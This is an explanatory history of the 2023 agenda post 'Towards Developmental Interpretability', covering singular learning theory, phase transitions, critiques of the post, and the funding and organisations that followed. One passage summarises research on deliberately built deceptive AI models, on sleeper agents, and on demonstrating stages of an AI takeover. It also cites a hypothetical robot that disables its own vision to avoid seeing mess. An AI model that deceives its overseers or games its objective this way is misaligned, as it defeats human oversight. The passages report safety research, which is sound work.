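# How the 2023 post "Towards Developmental Interpretability" helped launch a subfield of AI alignment

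## The theory behind the post and the meeting that produced it

On 12 July 2023, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden published a short post, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, on LessWrong, a discussion site where many researchers in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) share their work. The four authors proposed to study how structure forms inside a neural network while it trains, using tools from singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators had developed over some twenty years. The name "developmental interpretability" comes from a parallel with developmental biology, which explains a finished organism through the key steps of its growth from an embryo.

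### Networks and their loss landscapes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which measures the network's error, or loss, on a small batch of examples, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats with the next batch. Researchers picture this as movement across a loss landscape, where each possible setting of the parameters is a location and the loss at that setting is the height of the ground. A training run follows a mostly downhill path across it.

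Training produces a working network but no explanation of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a network performs internally, usually by studying one that is fully trained. The 2023 post shifted attention to how the network changes during training.

Many different settings of a network's weights produce exactly the same behaviour. A ReLU unit, a common building block, passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. This holds in every ReLU network, whatever it has learned. Other changes have no effect only at certain settings. For example, when a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. Mathematicians call this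 freedom "degeneracy". In episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Murfet, then at the University of Melbourne, told Daniel Filan that the concept matters because solutions that model the data in qualitatively different ways have different kinds of degeneracy, and SLT describes how these trade off against one another.

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which any change to the parameters changes the model's behaviour. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability distribution over parameter settings and updates it as data come in. In a regular model, the updated distribution, called the posterior, settles into an ever narrower bell curve around the best setting. Neural networks are singular models, which give Watanabe's singular learning theory its name. In these models, different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, and the posterior can jump from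 one region of settings to another as data come in.

### The free energy formula

To see why, divide the landscape into regions and ask how much of the posterior probability lies in each. The answer depends on a quantity called the free energy, F. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Watanabe proved a formula for F that holds as the number of data points grows, and its two leading terms are

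F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of data points, L is the loss per data point at the best setting in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, measures how complex the model is near that setting.

The term nL favours accuracy. Each new data point adds the region's error once more, so the term grows in proportion to n. The term λ log n favours simplicity. As data accumulate, only settings closer and closer to the best one fit well enough to keep much probability, and the volume of that neighbourhood shrinks roughly as n^(−λ). The volume shrinks faster in a narrow pit, which has a high λ, than in a valley with a long flat floor, which has a low λ.

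In simple cases, one can find λ by counting the directions in which the loss rises and dividing by two. Murfet gave Filan the example of a loss with ten variables. If the loss near its minimum looks like a sum of ten squares, it rises in every direction and λ is 10/2 = 5. If it looks like a sum of only eight squares, it stays flat in two directions and λ is 4. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 at every parameter setting, so only accuracy can favor one region over another. In a singular model λ varies, and a region that fits worse can still be favored if it is simpler, meaning that its λ is lower.

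For example, suppose region A is crude but simple, with L = 0.020 and λ = 5, and region B is accurate but complex, with L = 0.010 and λ = 20.

| Data points (n) | F of region A | F of region B | More probability in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 + 34.5 = 54.5 | 10 + 138.2 = 148.2 | A |
| 14,360 | about 335 | about 335 | neither |
| 100,000 | 2,000 + 57.6 ≈ 2,058 | 1,000 + 230.3 ≈ 1,230 | B |

With a thousand data points, the posterior strongly favors the simple region, A, although its error is twice as large as B's. With a hundred thousand, it strongly favors B. The switch comes near n = 14,360, and it is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. The odds are roughly 90 to 1 for A 500 data points before the crossing, and roughly 90 to 1 for B 500 after it. This sudden shift of the posterior from one region of parameter space to another, as data accumulate,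 is a Bayesian phase transition. If n keeps growing, the posterior always ends up favoring the more accurate region, and λ matters only between settings that fit equally well, as Liam Carroll explained in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor* (2023).

The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n. These become negligible with unlimited data, but every real dataset is finite, and Murfet conceded to Filan that this made it reasonable to doubt whether the predicted jumps would occur even in toy systems. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a few months after the post, showed that they do occur in at least one such system, a tiny network built to reconstruct six inputs after compressing them into two internal dimensions. Plotted in the plane, the network's weights tend to form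 regular polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. The difference in λ again comes from counting parameters, since three that are free in the pentagon are fixed in the hexagon, and each adds one half. The free energy formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points, and samples from the posterior showed it between 600 and 700.

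### Why a training run is a different thing

In the example above, regions A and B both exist from the start, and only the probability in each changes as n grows. An SGD run has one parameter setting at a time instead of a distribution, and that setting changes step by step, often on a dataset of fixed size. Deep learning researchers usually use "phase transition" to mean something they see in such a run, typically a loss that plateaus and then drops. This is a dynamical phase transition, which Chen and colleagues define by the run's path. It occurs when the run is near one critical point of the loss (where the slope is zero) and later near another, with no other critical point in between.

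A transition in the posterior need not appear in SGD training. The pentagon-to-hexagon switch appears clearly in the toy network's posterior, but Chen and colleagues did not observe it in SGD runs. They point out that two regions may be far apart or separated by a high loss barrier, which matters much less to the posterior, which can cover both regions, than to SGD, which has to move from one to the other. It is also possible that SGD can make this transition but rarely does.

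Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged the gap. They wrote that an SGD run is like a single particle, and physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition in a single particle. They still conjectured that most of what the deep learning literature calls phase transitions are phase transitions in the sense of SLT, because the same landscape shapes both the posterior and the path of SGD. This argument gives some reason to expect a link, but a shared landscape constrains where a run can pause without determining whether or when it will move on.

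Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who later reviewed the post and thought highly of the agenda, raised the same point, counting the relation between Bayesian inference and SGD as one of two missing pieces in SLT. Because exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, she suggested looking for a version of the theory based on a tractable algorithm. A critic responding to *The Plan 2025 Update*, a LessWrong post that called SLT or something like it probably necessary, objected that Bayesian learning has to visit every point in the landscape and try it on all the data, whereas SGD is a local search.

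### How the ground was prepared

Murfet came to the subject from algebraic geometry, the study of shapes that polynomial equations define. He told Filan that he began to think deep learning might have real scientific content because of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, and an early paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly with more data and size. Watanabe's 2009 book put Murfet's own field at the centre of statistics. Murfet at first thought this could not possibly be right and closed the book, but he returned to it later.

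The link to alignment began when Gietelink Oldenziel emailed Murfet to ask what SLT could contribute to the field. Murfet did not answer the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet replied that he did not think the theory was useful for alignment. He changed his mind after reading more about the problem, and by then he had also come to believe that AI capabilities would keep improving. He then sketched how the stage-by-stage learning that SLT describes might help explain how structure develops in networks.

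Murfet's "SLT for Alignment Plan" grew out of metauni, an online learning community he had founded that hosted hundreds of seminars. In a later application for money on the funding platform Manifund, Hoogland and his coauthors on the post name this plan as the first proposal of developmental interpretability. They credit a LessWrong sequence by Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel with first telling alignment researchers why SLT might matter to them.

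Hoogland's introduction, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023), shows how the group addressed that readership. He wrote it in a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, under Evan Hubinger, with feedback from Murfet and Gietelink Oldenziel. He cheerfully admits that the title is clickbait, and he opens by accusing statistical learning theory of lying. He then derives the free energy formula and, near the end, lists seven objections to singular learning theory that he considered weak and three that he considered serious. One of the serious objections concerned the relation between Bayesian inference and SGD, which he called his biggest source of doubt. This was the agenda's weakest point, and he had discussed it publicly months before the agenda had a name.

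In April 2023, the organisers announced a workshop called *Singularities against the Singularity*. They wanted to teach SLT to alignment researchers, start collaborations and develop new tools. They asked only for a technical undergraduate background, and participants could also follow online.

Meanwhile Carroll was turning his master's thesis into a course for self-study. In *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Carroll (2023) says he prepared the sequence with the workshop in mind. The Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from advanced technology, paid for it, and Murfet supervised and edited it. The four main parts appeared between 16 and 24 June. Carroll assumed that readers knew basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus but no algebraic geometry. He separated what Watanabe had proved from the theory's implications for modern deep learning and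 alignment, which were still speculative.

The comments under Carroll's introduction also showed the group early on how outsiders would respond to the theory. One reader asked for a plain account of where classical theory fails, and Carroll answered with a point-by-point comparison. Another reader thought the comparison unfair, arguing that classical theory does not simply count parameters, since one of its central measures, the VC dimension, depends only on how many different behaviours a class of models can produce. This reader agreed that VC theory fails to explain why neural networks generalise. Even so, a critic could fairly ask SLT's advocates to compare their theory with the best rival explanations as well as the oldest.

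The summit opened on 19 June 2023. The first week, "the Primer", consisted of introductory lectures on SLT, statistical physics and alignment. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) invited anyone to register for free and watch the live stream from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute. Lin also wrote that the Primer would outline a research agenda for applying the theory to alignment, so the organisers already had the agenda in mind when the meeting began. The second week was held in person in Berkeley and included research talks and a closer study of the mathematics behind the toy model of superposition. Watanabe gave a keynote address. The organisers reported on Manifund that about 140 people took part online and 40 in person.

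Some of those people had no prior stake in the theory. Filan, an alignment researcher and podcast host, had heard SLT come up in several conversations and took a week off to listen to the lectures. The recordings include him asking what he calls basic questions. A few weeks later, Hoogland and colleagues thanked Filan, Carroll and one other person for reading drafts of their post. Carroll had planned to end his own sequence with a part on alignment, but he replaced it with a link to the new agenda.

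The post appeared about ten days after the summit closed, and it could be short because the teaching had come first. Instead of deriving the free energy formula or proving that neural networks are singular, it could refer readers to Carroll's sequence and more than 20 hours of recorded lectures. Readers could also join a Discord server with people who had spent one or two weeks on the same material. The lectures led to further work. Leon Lang, for instance, expanded a single slide into an explanation of one step in the free energy derivation. Readers later reported that the Discord invitation had expired and that the link to the recordings was dead, and the author had to fix each one.

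## What the post argues and how agenda posts work

Hoogland and colleagues wrote a ten-minute read that had to serve researchers looking for a problem, funders who wanted a plan, and sceptics checking for weak points. According to LessWrong's *Research Agendas* tag page, which lists 180 posts, agenda posts make research more legible and encourage discussion of priorities.

### The argument, part by part

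The post opens by addressing researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who break a network down into features, the properties of the input that it represents, and circuits, the groups of connected units that compute with them. Hoogland and colleagues proposed to break down the network's training instead, one phase transition at a time, using SLT to define a phase. Both of their motivating examples came from mechanistic interpretability. One was a paper on induction heads, the parts of a language model that pick up a repeated pattern, so that after "ABABA" the model predicts "B". The other was the toy model of superposition. Readers who knew this research could see the proposal as a next step in their own work.

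The contrast with mechanistic interpretability was less sharp than it looked. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's name, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count training dynamics among its researchers' characteristic interests and give the induction heads paper as one example. The post added SLT to this existing interest.

"Towards Developmental Interpretability" acknowledges in a footnote that studying structure over training was not a new idea. It credits Teehan and colleagues, who in 2022 had called for more research on how functional units emerge inside large language models, and says that Naomi Saphra had proposed much the same thing. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Saphra compared researchers who look only at the final network with people who explain animals without evolution. She recommended that anyone analysing a trained model repeat the analysis on several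 checkpoints, the copies of the network that developers save during training. This was easy to do and needed no new theory, but she warned that causal claims would still need experiments.

Hoogland explained what the post added to Saphra's proposal only in the comments, after a reader quoted her at length. A paragraph in the main text would have made this clear to researchers. He wrote that the main difference was the emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them, and that comparing checkpoints would be one of the group's main activities in the first phase. A reader could therefore accept Saphra's proposal and much of the plan while doubting SLT.

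The post then gives three reasons to study phase transitions. The first is that they exist. As evidence, the post cites five papers, on subjects ranging from language models to the program AlphaZero's knowledge of chess, and a conjecture by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that such changes are everywhere. But the authors chose these papers because they show transitions, so the list cannot show how common transitions are. Some examples of structures that form gradually would have helped.

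Transitions should also be easy to find. In physics, some measurable quantities grow without limit at a second-order phase transition, and order appears on a large scale. SLT offers a few quantities to watch, including the learning coefficient, though the authors admitted that they did not yet know how to invent finer ones. Finally, transitions may be universal. Mice differ from one another, but their organs fit together in the same way, and very different materials can behave alike near a phase transition. If networks work like this, a finding about one would carry over to others. At this point in the post, the case for universality rests on analogy.

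"Towards Developmental Interpretability" adopts the working hypothesis that enough of what a network knows arises in transitions to make them a good organising principle for interpretability. It does not claim that everything the network knows arises this way. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that this undersold the case. He argued that transitions are the moments that matter most for safety, because the change is sudden and extrapolation fails. Between transitions, a network changes slowly, and people watching it can see where its behaviour is heading.

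Wentworth called his version hand-wavy, but it relies on a weaker assumption than the post's. It would hold even if only a tenth of a network's structure formed abruptly, as long as that tenth included something dangerous. It also requires more of the tools, because a warning has to come early enough to act on. Another reader, Mikhail Samin, asked whether the group expected to detect transitions in advance. Murfet answered that transitions did seem to show up in the learning coefficient before they showed up in the loss, for instance in the toy model, but he did not know whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. In her later review, Kosoy wrote that SLT might explain why networks generalise to new inputs, with or without phase transitions, and that this should be the main focus instead.

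The post then conjectures a link between these transitions and SLT's, and admits that nobody yet understood the precise relationship. Admitting this was wise, since sceptics would have found the gap anyway. The post is less candid when it says its authors had verified the details of the relationship by hand in the toy model, because its plan lists completing that analysis as a task and calls the existing work preliminary. The switch from pentagon to hexagon never appeared in Chen and colleagues' SGD runs, which also suggests that "verified" was too strong.

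The part on alignment is relevant to funders and to researchers who choose projects for their effect on safety. In the form the post calls mundane, developmental interpretability would detect when a network's structure changes, trace the change to a subset of the weights, and relate it to the structure already there. Evaluators would then know when and where to look. Ideally, developers could stop a dangerous capability from forming, or abort the training run. In the profound form, the research would treat a trained network as a program and the sequence of transitions as a record of how that program was built. This idea comes from the Curry-Howard correspondence in logic, under which a program in a simple formal language can be identified with a record of its construction.

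This division lets a cautious funder pay for the mundane version without believing the profound one. But the post never follows a single dangerous capability from its first trace in the weights to an evaluator's decision. Even a hypothetical example would have raised the awkward question of how anyone would know that a newly detected structure relates to deception rather than, say, grammar.

### The failure list and the plan

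"Towards Developmental Interpretability" describes four "Axes of Failure" under the heading "Reasons it won't work". Transitions could be too infrequent, if most important structures form gradually. They could be too frequent, if some of the weights are almost always in transition and researchers cannot tell which changes matter. They could be too large, if each one involves most of the network and researchers have to reinterpret all of it each time. They could also be too isolated, if the separate structures cannot be combined into an account of the model.

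A list like this earns some trust from sceptics and gives researchers something to attack. "Towards Developmental Interpretability" says its authors' confidence varied from one axis to another, but it gives no figures and offers evidence on only one axis. To counter "too large", it cites several findings that learning is fairly local. One is that models can perform very well even when training can adjust them along only a small number of directions.

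The list also omits Hoogland's biggest doubt, which is about the relation between Bayesian inference and SGD. The post discusses that relation, but not as a way the agenda could fail. Another omission is the possibility that the work succeeds and mainly helps developers build more capable systems. Samin asked about that too, and Murfet's reply did not address it.

None of the four axes has a threshold, so almost any result could count as survival. The authors could have turned "too infrequent" into a prediction, as an invented example shows. Suppose they had named 20 structures already found in trained networks, each with a numerical score, and defined a structure as "forming" at the step where its score reaches half its final value. Suppose they had also specified a detector, based on the LLC, that flags stretches of training as transitions. They could then have committed to keeping the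 working hypothesis if at least 12 of the 20 structures formed inside flagged stretches. If 6 or fewer did, they would conclude that transitions are too infrequent, and the group would stop organising its work around them. Any number in between would call for more cases.

The count means little without knowing how much of the training run the detector flags. If it flags 30 percent, and the structures form independently at random times, about 6 of the 20 will fall inside by chance, and the probability of 12 or more is about 1 in 200. If it flags 60 percent, an average of 12 will fall inside by chance, and the hypothesis will pass about six times in ten even if transitions are unrelated to structure. A detector loose enough to avoid the "too infrequent" problem can therefore run into the "too frequent" one, so the prediction also needs a cap on the flagged share.

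A list of famous structures would favour the hypothesis. Induction heads, for example, are famous partly because a visible bump in the loss accompanies them. It would be fairer to draw the 20 structures from studies that covered only finished networks.

The plan has two phases. The first, "sanity checks", was to last six months, and its headline task was to assemble a library of phase transitions. Because such a library can collect only successes, a more detailed item in the plan is better suited to testing the hypothesis. That item is to take networks already known to contain some structure, in areas from vision to code, and look back over their training for transitions. The group would also complete its analysis of the toy model and do the same for induction heads. The second phase, building new tools, has no stated length.

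"Towards Developmental Interpretability" measures the work in papers, which suits a funder, and its authors soon used the plan in a grant application. The post says they should have a clear idea after six months of whether developmental interpretability "has legs". It does not say what result would show that it doesn't, or give anyone outside the group a role in deciding.

The post ends by inviting readers to watch the summit lectures, join the Discord server, attend a follow-up summit planned for November 2023 or contribute to a project. The authors also promised an extended update, an FAQ and a post on open problems. The invitations give newcomers an easy first step, but critics can later check whether the authors kept their promises. The post's six research questions, such as what mathematical theory describes the structures that emerge, are too broad for a newcomer to start on alone.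 Including a few of the promised open problems would have given newcomers something more manageable to work on.

### Two other agenda texts

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways a machine learning system can cause accidents and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or disable its own vision so that it sees no mess. Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Model Organisms of Misalignment* in August 2023, a month after the developmental interpretability post. It proposed deliberately creating AI models that deceive or cheat and studying them under controlled conditions, much as biologists study disease in laboratory animals.

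| | Amodei and colleagues | Hoogland and colleagues | *Model Organisms of Misalignment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Five types of accident | A mathematical theory and six questions | Lack of evidence about the most feared failures |
| New name for a field | None | Developmental interpretability | Model organisms of misalignment |
| Plan | Suggested experiments for each problem | Two phases, the first of six months | Demonstrate each part of an AI takeover separately, then combine them |
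| Failure conditions | None listed | Four, without thresholds | Five objections with replies |
| Request to the reader | None | Join the Discord, a summit or a project | Apply for a job at Anthropic |

A list of problems does not depend on any one method. Amodei and colleagues suggested, for example, training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that its confidence still matches its accuracy on noisy or accented speech. An outside researcher could try this and know whether it had worked. Critics can also assess each problem separately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases to find what the original definitions had missed. The developmental interpretability post instead starts from a method. If SLT turned out to be the wrong tool, the rest of the agenda would closely resemble Saphra's advice to examine checkpoints.

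Hubinger and colleagues asked readers to accept less, since even someone who thought deceptive AI unlikely could join in to show why. They also said that if misaligned models proved hard to create, alignment was probably easier than people had feared, and that if such models proved easy to create, the danger was more common and researchers would have examples to study. The first inference is shaky because failure might mean only that current models are too weak, an objection they listed themselves. Still, they gave one fairly definite test. If standard training removed the deceptive behaviour from every model they had built to deceive, that would be evidence against the threat. Hubinger later discussed two papers from this agenda, "Sleeper Agents" and "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", in episode 39 of Filan's podcast AXRP (2024).

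Readers improved both 2023 texts. Wentworth gave a stronger argument for one, and a commenter on the other added a sixth objection, that AI companies would dismiss every specimen as not real misalignment.

### Names, recruits and movements

A new term can spread faster than the argument behind it. *10 Types of LessWrong Post* (2025) puts "concept handles" first among the site's genres and says such a post can work even if people forget 90 percent of it. But two readers of *Model Organisms of Misalignment* discovered in the comments that they had been using the new term differently, and another wondered whether "demonstrations of misalignment" would have worked as well.

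Mechanistic interpretability shows what can happen over a longer period. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 problem list, coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. Researchers then brought the term into the study of language models, where others were already doing similar work. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished four meanings, from a strict one that requires a causal explanation to a loose one that covers all interpretability research. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods, but Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making the subject popular and note that the label attracted students and grant money. Saphra also contributed to a review of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

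The meaning of "developmental interpretability" has begun to drift in the same way. Kendiukhov (2025) uses the term for the study of language models' training in general, with methods such as probing and circuit analysis. This is closer to Saphra's proposal than to the post's definition. Saphra still makes her case without the label, and told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of SGD. With the wider meaning, people could keep using the name even if SLT failed, but they could also more easily mistake any good result about training for support of the original bet.

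The other common worry about agenda posts is that they draw people, often junior ones, into work that may lead nowhere. Five weeks after the post appeared, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) raised this worry about interpretability as a whole in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, with figures on how many junior researchers' projects were in the field. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed with the general argument. He replied that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical uses, and that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. But he agreed that people were probably putting too much weight on it. His defence covers research whose applications are still unclear, but anyone who proposes an agenda should still say what would show that the research is failing to produce understanding. The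 missing thresholds matter most here, because without them a newcomer deciding whether to stay has nothing to measure progress against.

Sociologists have studied how such efforts gather support. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, liken intellectual change to a social movement. An organised group pursues a shared programme that is contentious in its field, and competes for attention and money. According to Luke Muehlhauser's summary of the theory in MIRI's *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people have complaints about the field's main tendencies. It is more likely to succeed if its members have access to resources and to places where they can have sustained contact with recruits, and if they frame their ideas to match the field's existing concerns.

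Developmental interpretability fits the part about recruitment best, because the summit and the Discord server gave the organisers sustained contact with potential recruits. The framing fits fairly well, since the authors tied their mathematics to familiar examples and to the fear of deceptive AI, although Wentworth made the most direct connection to safety. Funding was also potentially available, as Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities in the effective altruism movement had given millions for mechanistic interpretability research.

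Frickel and Gross's point about high-status dissenters fits this case poorly. Hoogland was new to alignment research, and Murfet and Watanabe were known for their work in other fields. There was also little complaint. Hoogland and colleagues presented mechanistic interpretability as their inspiration, and the commenters mostly asked questions or suggested improvements. Saphra's essay, with its charge of creationism, is much closer to the grievance they describe.

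One case is not enough to judge the theory. Muehlhauser called its propositions a starting point, and Frickel told him that case studies do not produce general knowledge. But Frickel thought scientists who wanted to change their field might use the theory as something like a recipe. In his view, new ideas are necessary but succeed only when their champions organise support for them. The recipe also works for bad ideas. Frickel's example was the dispute over climate change, in which he said the deniers had organised first.

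## From post to grant, staff and organisation

In the summer of 2023 the post's four authors applied on Manifund for money to run a six-month project. They described it as Phase 1 of the plan they had posted on LessWrong, and the tasks were much the same. They had no other funding yet, though they had sent broader requests to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

The application was worded more confidently than the post. In its summary, the applicants said they expected to gather enough evidence in six months "to confirm that DevInterp is a viable research program". This was an odd forecast, because the purpose of the proposed work was to find out whether the programme was viable. They also expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

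The post's list of ways the work could fail had left out the risk that it might help developers build more capable systems. The researchers later promised to assess this risk confidentially and included a fellowship for that work in their proposal. They thought the risk was quite low for the next year and were less sure about the longer term, but they declined to describe how the harm might come about.

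### The first grant

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to chosen people, called regrantors, who decide which projects to fund. Manifund launched its programme with about $2 million to allocate over six months. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that people with specialised knowledge or personal contacts notice opportunities that professional grantmakers miss.

Four regrantors backed the project: Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Hubinger, who gave the most, knew Hoogland from the mentoring programme MATS, which Kidd co-directed. Weinberg offered to add 10 percent to what other regrantors gave, and Hubinger accepted.

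The fullest published case for the grant came in 2025, when Jesse Richardson reviewed it in *What makes a good "regrant"?* after joining Manifund. He liked the novelty of applying SLT to alignment and thought the idea could matter a great deal if true, even if the strong version was unlikely. He praised the LessWrong write-up for its detail on why phase transitions might matter and for its "solid six-month plan". He also counted the team's experience, including running the summit, in the grant's favour.

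Richardson called his views low-confidence and said he was not well placed to judge the agenda's chances. A non-specialist could check most of his reasons by reading the post, which suggests the post was useful to funders. But Richardson wrote when Timaeus was already a success, and Hubinger, who knew Hoogland's work firsthand, needed the post less.

Accounts of the total differ slightly. Timaeus reported $142,000 when it launched and $145,000 in a later update. Richardson put the four regrantors' contributions at $143,200. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) rounds the grant to $143,000. But it also lists $599,700 raised in 2023, including $455,000 from SFF, which leaves about $144,700 from other sources.

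Manifund dates the grant to August 2023, within about seven weeks of the post. Hoogland told Richardson that the grant let the team start months earlier than it otherwise would have. Because the grant was public, other funders could see who was backing the work and why, and Hoogland was "pretty sure" this helped with SFF funding. Manifund says that early public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped too. Richardson thought the later funding would probably have come anyway.

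### Hiring and meetings

About half the grant was for research assistants. In August 2023 the team published an *Open call for research assistants in developmental interpretability*, offering $70,000 in total for one to four people over six months. At the default wage of $17.50 an hour, this was enough for nearly four full-time assistants. The team preferred skilled programmers who knew no SLT to less experienced ones who knew some. This suited a project whose first task was to run experiments on many networks, and it opened the field to people who didn't know the mathematics.

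Some readers objected to the pay. One said they would have applied at $50 an hour, but calculated that the actual rate was 76 percent below the minimum for a machine learning engineer at Google. Hoogland replied that academia was the better comparison, that assistants would also receive mentorship and training, and that the founders were paying themselves even less. A doctoral student earning about $40,000 a year was unconvinced, because a doctorate leads to a credential that employers recognise worldwide and the new group could offer no equivalent. Hoogland expected most hires to come from outside the United States, and a reader in Chiang Mai, Thailand, agreed that the pay was good there.

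This exchange is relevant to the worry that agenda posts draw junior people into work that may lead nowhere. The assistants would carry some of that risk through low pay and a six-month contract. But the call mentioned possible permanent roles, and at least some of the early assistants stayed into the following year.

The meetings reached different audiences. *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* (2023) describes an informal workshop of the same name, held at the University of Amsterdam from 18 to 21 September. The organisers planned introductory talks from machine learning, statistics and geometry, followed by a close look at a new paper on estimating the learning coefficient. They expected to have time only to touch on developmental interpretability, so a mathematician could take part without accepting the agenda or even knowing much about it.

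A hackathon in Melbourne followed in October, and on 22 October the group announced Timaeus, a nonprofit research organisation named after the character in Plato's dialogue. The launch post was more direct about the main uncertainty than the July post had been. Timaeus considered the strongest critique of developmental interpretability to be that phase transitions exist, but nobody knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment. It said it could use another $500,000 immediately and, if the research went as expected, would try to raise $1 million to $5 million in the second quarter of 2024. Hubinger, its largest early backer, was also one of its two advisers.

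The Oxford conference, the follow-up summit promised in the July post, ran from 5 to 12 November at Wytham Abbey, which provided food and lodging. *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!* (van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) referred applicants to the agenda post for the link between SLT and alignment, and also welcomed people who doubted the arguments about AI risk. The conference filled up, and Timaeus (2024) reported that academics came from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, and that a two-day programme afterwards introduced senior researchers to long-term open problems.

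By then the organisers had also made it easier for newcomers to start. Timaeus published a software package with introductory notebooks and a list of open problems, which the July post had promised. MATS's *Developmental Interpretability* describes a training stream under Murfet and Hoogland in which applicants spent about ten hours on a small open problem and wrote up their progress. The July post had not offered a starter task like this.

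### From SLT meetings to a wider conference series

The later ILIAD conferences covered theoretical alignment as a whole. Gietelink Oldenziel and Nora Ammann announced the first one, which took place at Lighthaven in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024. Hoogland led the SLT track, one of five workshop tracks. The others included the foundations of agency and the use of causal models to study agents' incentives. ILIAD (2025) reported about 120 attendees and nine workshop papers, which took more than eight months to publish.

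ILIAD (2025) planned for more than 100 people at the second conference, ODYSSEY, held from 25 to 29 August 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference* records two Open Philanthropy grants, totalling $326,630, to the organisation Epistea to support ODYSSEY. ILIAD planned for 150 to 200 people at the third conference, in August 2026. Both attendance figures are targets, so they show that the organisers expected growth but not how many people came.

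Gietelink Oldenziel, who co-wrote the post, now directs Iliad, a separate organisation that runs the series. Iliad (2026) says it started in May 2025 and has about 15 to 20 full-time staff. Its four-week course on theoretical alignment had about 16 participants in April 2026 and 37 in August. Iliad also wants to incubate new research bets similar to Timaeus.

### Money and staff

Timaeus grew steadily, but more slowly than its founders had hoped. In February 2024 it had six people, paid well below the usual AI safety salaries, and named a shortage of senior researchers as its main bottleneck. That summer it posted another funding request on Manifund, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, seeking $670,000 to apply its methods to practical safety problems. It received $80,680, about 12 percent. Other funders made up the difference, and Timaeus (2025) reported a much larger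 budget for the following year.

| Date | Money | Team |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | About $145,000 | 4 |
| February 2024 | Enough to last until October | 6 |
| Mid-2024 | About $800,000 raised since October 2023 | 6.5 full-time equivalents |
| February 2025 | About $2.5 million for 2025 | 8, soon up to 12 |

The $800,000 came from Manifund, SFF, the Long Term Future Fund and AISTOF, another funder of AI safety work. According to Manifund, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. Timaeus also raised pay, offering $70,000 to $140,000 a year for jobs starting in April 2025, compared with about $36,000 for a full year at the 2023 hourly rate.

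Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, said he contributed to the 2024 request because he was impressed by how quickly Timaeus had built a team that worked well together. He had not evaluated the research in depth and did not understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach was tractable. He had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice, but he trusted the team to change direction if this one failed. Gleave also disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's offices.

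### The merger into Resolution

In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team to form a large nonprofit called Sequent. The two groups had already worked together, including on projects the institute funded. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) described Timaeus as an "alignment theory startup", without mentioning developmental interpretability. Two weeks after the launch, the founders changed the name to Resolution because a friend's new company was already called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

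Resolution's founding team of seven includes Hoogland, van Wingerden and Murfet, who had given up a tenured post to direct research at Timaeus. Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, heads the research. Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

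This was Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, but it came while the funder was expanding its grantmaking broadly. The funder's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, up from $351 million in 2025. It describes Resolution as an organisation led by Irving that is scaling rigorous alignment research, and doesn't mention Timaeus or SLT.

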